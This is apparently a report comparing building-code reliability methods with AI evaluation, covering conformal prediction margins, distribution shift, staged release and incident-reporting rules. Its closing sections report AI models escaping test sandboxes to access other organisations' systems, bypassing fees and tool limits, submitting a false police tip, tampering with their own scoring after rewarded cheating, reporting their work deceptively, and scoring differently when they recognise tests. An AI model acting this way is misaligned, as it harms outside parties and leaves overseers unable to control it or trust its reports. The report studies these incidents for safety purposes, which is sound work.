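*Integrating Machine Learning Models into Building Codes and Standards* (2024) proposes a way to get machine-learning models accepted as replacements for building-code equations. The developer lists the properties of an existing equation, such as which inputs should raise the predicted strength, and trains a model that keeps those properties and gives similar predictions. Engineers could use the model once it passes a set of similarity and performance checks. The paper reports success with seven types of calculation from codes in North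 America, Australia and elsewhere.

Checking the direction of each effect would catch contradictions like the one over wall ties. Similarity to the old equation is a weaker test, because a model that closely matched the 1963 shear formula would also have overestimated the strength of deep slabs. A committee needs measurements from real structures to approve a model that departs from the old rule. For cellular beams, it would need tests of long beams under evenly spread loads and of beams that fail in shear. Degtyarev and colleagues knew of no published tests with evenly spread loads and no suitable tests of shear failure.

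## Error margins for learned models and what distribution shift does to them

Conformal prediction sets a margin around a learned model's predictions by ranking the errors the model made on cases outside its training data. Unlike the safety factors in the last section, it doesn't require the bias and scatter of the errors or an assumption about the shape of their distribution. The margin has a guaranteed maximum failure rate for any model, provided that new cases resemble the ones already tested.

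### Split conformal prediction step by step

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes split conformal prediction, the most common version of conformal prediction. Suppose a developer has trained a model to predict beam strength and wants a margin that fails for at most 5% of new beams.

1. The developer holds out 99 tested beams that played no part in training.
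2. For each one, the developer calculates how far the prediction was from the measured strength.
3. The developer sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. The margin is the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted failure rate and n is the number of held-out cases. Here that is 0.95 × 100, so the margin is the 95th smallest error.
5. The developer adds this margin to every new prediction and subtracts it, which gives a range.

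If the 95th smallest error is 40 kips, a beam with a predicted strength of 300 kips gets a range of 260 to 340.

The proof adds the new beam's error, which nobody knows yet, to the other 99 and ranks all 100 by size. If nothing distinguishes the new beam from the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. In 95 of those ranks it is no larger than the margin, so the range contains the true strength with at least 95% probability.

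The condition is called exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines as meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the errors are then large and the range is wide.

### Comparison with a safety factor

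An engineer worries mainly about beams that are weaker than predicted, so a better measure of error is predicted strength divided by measured strength. If the 95th smallest of the 99 ratios is 1.18, the developer divides every prediction by 1.18, and no more than 5% of new beams should be weaker than their reduced predictions. The 1.18 works like a partial factor for model error, but it doesn't cover uncertain loads, which a code calibration combines with strength in a single calculation.

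Like the American specification for cold-formed steel, conformal prediction requires more margin when there are few tests. It does this by using n + 1 in place of n, the number of tests. The steel specification still gives a usable factor after three tests because it assumes that errors are lognormal. Without such an assumption, three tests can't guarantee a failure rate below 25%. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the method is a version of the statistician Samuel Wilks's tolerance limits, which predate machine learning.

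The guarantee holds on average over all the held-out sets the developer might have drawn, and an unlucky set gives a margin that is too small. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves that the spread in coverage, the share of new cases inside the margin, depends only on the target and the number of held-out cases. With 1,000 held-out cases and a target of 90%, coverage falls between 88% and 92% about 96% of the time, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). With 100 cases, the corresponding range is roughly 84% to 95%.

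### How many cases a rare failure needs

The position (1 − α)(n + 1) can't be higher than n, since there are only n errors. Rearranging gives n ≥ 1/α − 1. With fewer cases than that, the method returns an infinite margin. The table applies this to failure rates from the earlier sections, as if prediction error were the only uncertainty. With the minimum number of cases, the margin is the largest error, and there is a 14% chance that the true failure rate is more than double the target. The last column gives the number of cases needed to be 95% sure that the largest error is a large enough margin.

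| Reliability index β | Failure rate | Minimum held-out cases | Cases needed to be 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 in 160 | 160 | 480 |
| 3.0 | 1 in 740 | 740 | 2,200 |
| 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 | 13,800 | 41,000 |

The 744 shear tests that Slobbe and colleagues used would therefore be just enough to support a β of 3.0, with the margin set by the worst slab in the database. For the Eurocode's target of 3.8, the margin would be infinite. Code writers get a finite factor from the same tests by assuming a shape for the tail, the part of the distribution beyond the worst test. A developer may be able to run 41,000 cases if a computer can mark the model's answers, but testing 41,000 slabs to failure is impractical.

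Developers can also extrapolate, with a weaker assumption about the tail. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, fit a curve only to the errors S above a high threshold u:

P(S > y) ≈ P(S > u) · (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the spread of the large errors and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. Statistical theory shows that the tails of most distributions approach this shape as the threshold rises. The researchers then set the margin at the top of a confidence interval for the extrapolated error, to allow for a poor fit.

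They tested the method on one-day-ahead forecasts of the river Aare's flow through Bern. They trained the forecasting models on records up to 1951, used the next ten years to calculate held-out errors, and tested on 38 more years. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the ordinary conformal margin was infinite. The extrapolated margin was finite, and with every forecasting model the flow exceeded it no more often than the target rate. But the test is a weak check on so rare a failure, because the target rate implies only 1.4 expected exceedances in 38 years. Even if the true failure rate were twice the target, there would be nearly a one in four chance of seeing no more than one exceedance.

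Pasche and colleagues also ended the test period in 1999 because a major distribution shift affected the later records. That was reasonable for a study of extrapolation, but a flood-warning service would have had to keep forecasting.

### What a shift does to a fixed margin

Suppose a model's errors are lognormal, its predictions are right on average, and the scatter is 0.10 during testing. The developer sets a margin of three standard deviations and doesn't change it. If the scatter later grows to 0.15, the same margin is only two standard deviations wide.

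| Failure rate in testing | Margin (factor) | Failure rate after the shift | Increase | Margin now needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.18 | 14% | 2.7 times | 1.28 |
| 0.135% (β = 3.0) | 1.35 | 2.3% | 17 times | 1.57 |
| 0.007% (β = 3.8) | 1.46 | 0.57% | 78 times | 1.77 |

The same shift multiplies the failure rate by more when the margin was set to allow a lower rate. A team that checks its model at a 5% failure rate, which takes relatively few tests to measure, would see the rate less than triple and could badly underestimate the shift's effect on a much stricter target.

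Structures are partly protected from distribution shift because model error is only one of several uncertainties in their design. With a scatter of 0.10 in its strength formula and β set at 3.0, the steel beam from the section on target reliability has a failure rate of 0.135%. If the scatter grows to 0.15, the failure rate rises to only about 0.3%. When people act directly on a learned model's output, no other uncertainty reduces the effect of the shift.

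With language models, the margin can fail even if neither the model nor the questions change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions, using as the margin a set of answers that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. They varied two settings that operators often change. Quantization saves memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely. Temperature adjusts the output by making the model's probabilities more even when it is high and more extreme when it is low.

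The researchers fixed the settings in use at strong quantization and a low temperature. On MMLU-Pro, a hard set of questions, coverage was 90.2% when the cut-off was based on held-out errors measured at those same settings. When the errors were measured at the other 11 combinations of settings, coverage averaged 63.9% and was 50.8% for the worst combination. The researchers don't offer a mechanism, but the temperature probably explains much of the drop. At a high temperature, a model that guesses wrong still gives the correct answer some probability, and the developer sets the cut-off accordingly. At a low temperature that probability shrinks to almost nothing, so the correct answer drops out of the set.

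The damage also varied considerably between tasks. With mismatched settings, average coverage was 82.7% on easier common-sense questions and stayed within a few points of the target on a task about choosing phone actions. A developer therefore can't assume that a change that is harmless on one task will be harmless on another. An operator can avoid this problem by measuring the errors again whenever the settings change, as long as somebody records the settings.

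### Weighting the old cases

If the mix of inputs changes but their relationship to outcomes doesn't, the developer can still use the old errors by reweighting them, a method Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019. Each held-out case gets a weight equal to how common such inputs are now divided by how common they were before, and the developer picks the margin from the weighted ranking of errors.

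In the earlier example, hard cases grow from a fifth of the total to half, so each hard case in the held-out set now counts 2.5 times and each easy one 0.625 times. This weighting corrects the margin, but a thousand held-out cases now provide only about as much information as 640 unweighted ones. For a new hard case, they can't support a failure rate below 0.25%, compared with 0.1% before the shift. The Bern study also lost information this way. It gave less weight to days from other seasons, and even five years of daily records were too few for an ordinary conformal margin with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

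Weighting can't help where there are no old cases to weight. If every tested slab is shallow, reweighting the tests won't show how a 4-metre-deep slab fails. The weights are also hard to estimate for text. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates them by converting each prompt into a list of several hundred numbers that represent its meaning, then training a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. If there are equal numbers of old and new prompts, and the classifier gives a held-out prompt a 75% chance of being new, that prompt's weight is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3.

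When the new prompts are very different from the old ones, the new case's weight is far larger than all the others, and the answer set grows to include every possible answer. Lin and colleagues prevent this by replacing that weight with the largest weight in the held-out set. They report more reliable coverage than the standard method on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. The replacement makes the answer sets more useful but removes some protection where the new prompts are least like the old ones.

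All of this assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed. If it has, as may have happened with fever and sepsis during the pandemic, an analyst can match the new patients' ages and temperatures perfectly and still get the wrong margin.

### Updating the margin as outcomes arrive

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a rule in 2021 that works for changes of either kind, because it uses outcomes:

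αt+1 = αt + η(α − errt)

Here α is the target failure rate, and αt is the rate the developer uses at step t to pick the margin from the ranked errors. The term errt is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 if it fell inside, and η sets how fast the rule reacts. With a target of 10% and an η of 0.02, one miss lowers αt by 0.018, which widens the next margin. Each success raises αt by 0.002, so nine successes cancel one miss. If more than one prediction in ten misses, the margin keeps widening.

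The average failure rate approaches the target however the data change, but slowly. After 1,000 predictions with these settings, the average is guaranteed only to be within 4.6 percentage points of the 10% target. Failures may also cluster just after a shift, when people most need the margin.

The rule works poorly for rare failures. With a target of 0.135% and the same η, a single miss pushes αt below zero, which makes the margin infinite. Each success then raises αt by only 0.000027, so the margin stays infinite for at least the next 690 predictions. A smaller η avoids this but makes the rule respond far more slowly to a real change.

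Late outcomes can also make drops in coverage longer and deeper. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) simulated a 1.5-fold growth in scatter, the same as in the table above, with a target coverage of 90%. They measured how long coverage stayed below 89% in its first dip after the change. The dip lasted 158 steps when outcomes arrived 5 steps late and 243 steps when they arrived 40 steps late. When scatter grew eightfold, the dip was slightly shorter with the longer delay (143 steps against 165), although coverage generally fell further when the delay was longer.

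These recovery times are probably optimistic, because El Halabi and Brandt chose η for each delay by comparing results over whole simulations. An operator can't know in advance which value will suit the next shift. When errors were stable, adapting faster by raising η from 0.001 to 0.128 worsened a combined score for width and misses by about 7% and did not improve coverage.

A long delay also makes the rule overshoot, because the developer issues many predictions before seeing whether the last correction worked. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) limits this by capping η at 0.5 divided by the delay, or about 0.03 in a test on consumer complaints with a delay of 15. The cap is a rule of thumb, and the paper's main performance bound covers only immediate feedback.

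*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that a guarantee can still hold when outcomes arrive late, if the delay is independent of the outcomes. In a hospital, the delay often depends on the outcome. Patients who recover quickly go home, and their records are complete within days, while complicated cases take weeks. The early results would then look better than the full record, and the rule would narrow the margin when it should widen it.

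Some outcomes needed to measure a model's performance in use are never observed. If staff treat a patient because of an alert, nobody finds out whether sepsis would have developed without treatment. Similarly, a floor beam that never meets its design load provides no measurement of its strength. *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou, 2023) proposes a way to estimate performance without these outcomes. The method removes cases from the original test set until the rest produce the same pattern of activity inside the network as the cases met in use, then measures performance on those that remain. The paper tests the method only in a small prototype with handwritten digits, and like weighting, the method can't detect a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes.

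### Margins for the worst case

A developer who expects a shift but can't say which one may choose a margin large enough for every distribution within some distance of the tested one. Training a model to handle the same range of distributions is called distributionally robust optimisation. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to conformal margins and describes the distance with two numbers, ρ and ε. A fraction ρ of cases may change in any way, and the error on every other case may grow by up to ε. The margin is then ε plus the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the errors, instead of the 1 − α quantile alone.

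This adds little to the margin when the target failure rate is high. With a 5% target and a ρ of 2%, the developer uses the 97th percentile of the errors instead of the 95th, which raises the factor only from 1.18 to 1.21 for the lognormal errors above with no ε. But if ρ reaches the target rate α, the rank reaches 100% and the margin becomes infinite. A β of 3.0 corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.14%, so a developer aiming for it can't allow for arbitrary change in 0.14% of cases with any finite margin.

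The margin therefore depends heavily on the kind of change the developer allows for. When scatter grows from 0.10 to 0.15, the old and new error distributions differ by 19% as measured by ρ. A margin based on ρ alone would have to be infinite to cover that difference, even at a 5% failure rate, yet the table above shows that a factor of 1.28 would be enough. This is because a margin based on ρ must also cover far worse changes, such as a fifth of all predictions being wildly wrong.

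Real shifts are often milder than the worst case. *C-GRPO* (2026) trained a language model and set its margin on school mathematics problems, then tested it on increasingly unfamiliar tasks. Even on very hard science questions, coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum. Doula and Mühlhäuser used a narrower set of possibilities. They calculated a cut-off for each of their 12 combinations of settings and used the most cautious one, which brought coverage back to 90% in nearly every case but made the answer sets larger. This works because the operator can list all the settings in advance, which is impossible for the ways in which patients or users might change.

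The size of the allowance is usually a matter of judgement. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that developers tune it or choose it by validation because they can't calculate it from a formula. Code committees have the same difficulty when they choose a margin for climate change, although they can at least start from physical projections.

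### Detecting a shift and falling back

An operator can also keep the original margin and watch for signs that it no longer applies. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes an alarm that works without outcome data. A small neural network takes one old input and one new input and predicts which is more recent. If nothing has changed, it will be right half the time on average. The alarm keeps a running score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1.46 after each correct prediction and by 0.54 after each wrong one, and sounds if the score reaches 100. Because the two multipliers average 1, the expected score stays at 1 when there is no shift, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

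Even if every guess is right, the alarm needs 13 new cases to go off. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of an aircraft steering along a runway by camera. The alarm took about 15 runs on average to detect a degraded camera, compared with 38 for an older method, and 22 runs to detect a new airport, compared with 63.

Those were large changes. The score tends to grow only if the network guesses correctly more than 62% of the time, so with these settings a subtle shift could go unnoticed indefinitely. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can limit false alarms but can't guarantee how soon a real shift will trigger the alarm. The alarm also responds to harmless changes in the inputs, and it doesn't respond if only the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes.

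If outcomes do arrive, an operator should track the size of the errors as well as the number of failures. After the shift in the table above, a margin set for a β of 3.8 fails about once in 180 predictions, so an operator who counts only failures might see no sign of trouble until a serious one occurs. The errors on ordinary cases have grown too, and a standard test on 30 of those cases would detect the larger scatter more than nine times in ten, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The test requires a measured value for each outcome, as in a strength test, because a record of only "right" or "wrong" contains much less information.

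An alarm helps only if the operator has a fallback, and the right response depends on what changed. Hindy and colleagues run one alarm on the camera images and another on the model's outputs. If the images are noisy but the outputs are normal, the camera is probably failing and should be replaced. If the outputs change as well, the aircraft has probably entered a new environment, and the developers need to collect more data and retrain the model. Until then, the operator can widen the margin, return to a simpler method with a longer record, or hand the decision to a person. An engineer whose beam falls outside a learned model's tested range can use the design guide, even if that uses more steel than necessary. A company that has entirely replaced its older method may not have that option.

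### Groups hidden by the average

Even without distribution shift, a margin can meet its target failure rate overall and still fail for most cases in one group. Suppose 5% of a collection of shear tests are on deep members, and a developer sets a single conformal margin for the 2014 US shear formula with a 5% failure rate. With the biases and scatter that Aguilar and colleagues measured, nearly nine in ten deep members would be weaker than their design strength, but so few of the others would be that the overall rate would still be 5%.

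Pasche and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the failure rate for every possible input. But a developer can choose groups in advance and guarantee the rate for each one by ranking its errors separately. Each group then needs at least 740 held-out cases of its own for a β of 3.0. Ten groups need at least 7,400, and a small group may never have enough.

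The developer also has to know which groups matter. For a language model, these might be defined by language, subject, type of user, or some feature of the prompts that nobody has thought to record.

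## Conditions of use, staged release and incident reporting for deployed AI

Nobody can calculate a margin for situations that were missing from the tests. Regulators therefore also limit where people may use a model and how its maker may change it, and they specify what the maker must report when it fails. Structural design codes apply similar controls through ranges of validity, consequence classes, approval procedures and revision after failures. Several AI rules now include similar practices, though few of them contain numbers.

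### Conditions of use in medicine and on the road

US law ties a medical device to its intended use, meaning the patients and purpose for which the maker has shown that it works. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It is for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with such damage, and it accepts photographs from only one model of camera. If a photograph is too poor to analyse, the system gives no diagnosis and the operator takes another.

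*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 patients. The goal was to detect 85% of those with more than mild retinopathy, and the system detected 87.2%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could have been below the goal. A structural specification would account for that uncertainty by lowering the design strength. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the nearest equivalent is a lower threshold for reporting disease, which catches more cases but sends more healthy people to a specialist.

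The software cannot determine from a photograph whether a patient already has a diagnosis, so the clinic has to check. US doctors may also use an authorised device outside its intended use on their own responsibility, because the intended-use limit applies mainly to how the maker markets the device. Engineers have less freedom because a beam connection outside its prequalified range needs new tests.

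For an automated vehicle, the range of validity is its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather the company designed it for. California requires companies to declare this domain and to certify that their vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to prompt the driver to take over as it nears its limits. If the driver doesn't respond within about 10 seconds, the car begins to stop by itself.

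A car can therefore check continuously whether it is within its range of validity, which a design formula for concrete cannot do. The check covers only conditions that the company thought of and the car can measure, such as location, speed and rain. The fallback can also be the wrong response. On 2 October 2023, another car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall report, the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, and it was programmed to pull over after that type of collision.

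### Risk classes without a failure target

The EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, sorts AI systems by risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended it and postponed many of its requirements. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe.

| Class | Example | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Scoring people by their social behaviour | No sale or use | February 2025 |
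| High risk, listed uses | Screening job applicants | Risk management, testing, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High risk, regulated products | AI safety component in a toy | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency risk | Chatbot | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filter | None | |

When a building moves from the Eurocode's middle consequence class to its highest, the target reliability index β rises from 3.8 to 4.3, and the calculated failure probability falls by a factor of about 8.5. For a beam whose strength has a coefficient of variation of 0.13, the short European formula used earlier then requires about 5% more strength, plus a further allowance on the load side. By contrast, a higher class under the AI Act adds procedures and documents, but no formula connects them to a failure rate.

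The AI Act also leaves more of the classification to the maker than structural codes do. A grandstand belongs in the highest structural class because of the crowd it holds, regardless of how its owner describes it. Under the 2026 amendment, whether an AI system has a safety function depends on the purpose set by its provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. However, a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

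The Act sets no numerical failure target. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and providers must test them against thresholds that the providers choose in advance. Providers declare the measured accuracy in the instructions for use. Two providers of the same kind of system could choose very different error rates and both argue that they comply.

Technical standards could narrow that choice, but most of them don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Legislators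 usually adopt construction codes that engineers have already written, but they passed the AI Act before its standards were ready. That delay was one reason the high-risk rules were postponed.

EU rules for fully automated vehicles come closest to setting a target. A note in *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* suggests manufacturers could consider a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but they may also use other measures. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet meets the suggested limit, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. A thousand vehicles driving 12 hours a day would take nearly seven years to accumulate those hours, and their software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

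California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The definition sets how severe the outcome must be, but not how unlikely a developer must make it.

### Approving changes in advance

*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) counts four Google model releases in seven weeks. At that rate, Google would release about 90 models in the three years between editions of the International Building Code, and over 600 between the first and second generations of the Eurocodes. A committee that had to approve each model would fall behind almost immediately.

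The FDA deals with a milder form of this problem by approving the procedure for changing a device before the maker changes anything. Congress gave it that power in December 2022, in section 515C of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. The FDA's August 2025 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, sets out what a change control plan should contain. For example, the maker of a retina scanner might submit a plan for supporting a second camera later.

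1. The maker describes the planned change. "Support this camera" is specific enough to test, whereas "improve the model" is not.
2. The maker writes a protocol. It covers how to collect and separate the data, how to retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how to inform users.
3. The maker assesses what could go wrong with each change and with all of them together. A version that works on the new camera might do worse on the old one.
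4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and authorises both.
5. The maker later retrains the model and runs the tests. If the new version passes, the maker records the results and releases it without a new application. If it fails, the maker may not release it under the plan.

A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application under the ordinary rules. Unlike a prequalified connection, a change control plan covers versions nobody has tested yet, so their safety depends on the tests in the protocol.

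Those tests can become weaker with repetition. If a harmful update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a maker who tries 14 such updates has about an even chance of getting at least one through. Reusing the same test cases makes this worse, because developers learn what scores well on them. Small losses can also add up. If each version may be one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, sensitivity could fall from 87% to 77% over ten updates without any of them failing a test. Also comparing every version with the original would prevent this.

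The AI Act similarly doesn't require a new assessment when a system that keeps learning in use changes in ways the provider specified in the first assessment. The 2026 amendment also exempts most high-risk systems already in use before the new rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. This resembles the treatment of buildings approved under an old load map. However, high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

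### Utah's prescription pilot

A company can release software to a few people first and watch what happens, which is rarely possible in construction. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each decision after it is made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a mistake.

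Suppose the physicians find no serious errors, such as a cream to which the patient is known to be allergic. If the true error rate is p and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that the record leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean cases the upper bound is about 3%, and after 500 it is about 0.6%. A single serious error among the 500 would raise it to about 0.9%. The table shows how likely a clean record is at different true error rates.

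| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 100 cases | Chance of none in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.6% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

The first stage can therefore reveal a system that often makes serious mistakes, but it would miss a 1% error rate more than a third of the time. Reaching an upper bound of 1 in 740, the calculated failure rate for a β of 3.0, would take about 2,200 cases without a serious mistake. A weaker standard may be acceptable for acne creams, but the same 500 cases would be much less adequate as evidence for a drug that can kill.

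The calculation also assumes that the reviewing physicians notice every serious error. If they catch only four in five, the bounds rise to about 3.7% and 0.75%. Physicians may also catch fewer errors as they get used to approving good prescriptions.

Patients are less protected in the second stage than in the first because the physician sees each decision only after the AI has made it. With a 1% error rate, about four of those 400 patients would receive a seriously wrong prescription. The weekly samples in the third stage are mainly for detecting later changes, which small samples do slowly. If a physician checked 20 cases a week and the error rate had risen to 1%, there would still be about a 13% chance that ten weeks of samples would contain no errors.

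The count also has to come from the version in use. If a company changes its model after the 300th patient, the first 300 reviews are evidence about the old version. A developer that releases four models in seven weeks may not have time to complete such a count for any of them.

### Duties to report incidents

A staged release lasts weeks or months, and rarer failures appear later, so regulators also require companies to report what goes wrong in use.

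| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Covers high-risk systems, whose rules start in December 2027 | Death, serious harm, major disruption of infrastructure or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, less for the gravest cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
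| California SB 53 | Took effect in January 2026 | Catastrophic harm, injury from loss of control, some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, to apply from January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours |
| US *Standing General Order 2021-01* on vehicle automation | Amended in June 2025 | Serious crashes | 5 days |

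The part of the Act containing Article 73 applies from August 2026, but the article has little effect yet because the articles that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. Steptoe notes that the duty for general-purpose models was not postponed.

Regulators and companies have the most experience with the vehicle order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) introduced in 2021. It covers crashes in which an automated system was in use at any time during the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot avoid a report by having the system hand control to the driver at the last moment. Companies must also file monthly reports on many minor crashes involving driverless cars. NHTSA publishes the data, though companies may ask it to withhold some details.

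Crash counts alone can't show whether one company's cars are safer than another's. The order does not require companies to report the distance driven, and a large fleet will have more crashes than a small one. Cars with better sensors and data links also detect more of their own crashes.

Incident reports also depend on the company giving a full and accurate account. Cruise's first reports on the San Francisco crash left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, once officials had learned of the dragging, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. The recall covered 950 Cruise vehicles and did not require other companies to change their cars, even if those cars would have made the same mistake.

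### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

AI developers have also disclosed failures that caused too little harm for most of these laws to cover. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the three cases it found in which its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers.

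The first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August in further test records while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The review found no other case as serious. The scan was far larger than any survey of buildings could be, but a Claude model checking records of Claude models is not fully independent, because it may overlook behaviour that it would itself consider reasonable.

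In all four cases, Anthropic's testing partner told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration itself. The Silver Bridge had the same weakness. Anthropic added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before every run, and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment.

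To investigate causes, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment resembles the tests in which investigators broke full-size copies after the Surfside collapse. Anthropic's experiment shows that such tasks can produce this behaviour, but the company says they were not the sole cause of its incidents.

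In October the company disclosed some milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

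One of the forms was a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The tip had gone to spam, but the police still called the delay unacceptable. The headline of the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

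A false tip that hurt nobody probably isn't a serious incident under the EU or California definitions. It is closer to the near misses that engineers report confidentially. Anthropic published its account voluntarily but left out the names of the organisations and some technical details to avoid exposing the organisations' weaknesses. These omissions give other developers less to check against their own systems.

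### OpenAI's decision not to release a model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in tests of staying within its authorised task and of reporting what it had done.

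Using the predecessor as the standard resembles the American calibration of 1980. Both work best when errors affect old and new equally, and test results for AI models may not meet that condition. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for models that most often misidentified a test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose substantially raised or lowered its score.

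In engineering terms, these tests are conservative on average, but the bias differs from model to model. A new model could therefore score below its predecessor partly because it misreads tests more often. Shelving it could still be reasonable, since a company has little evidence from real use before release and a wrong release may do more harm than a delay. But a pass mark based on one model's scores may be too strict or too lenient for the next.

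### Who investigates and whom a finding binds

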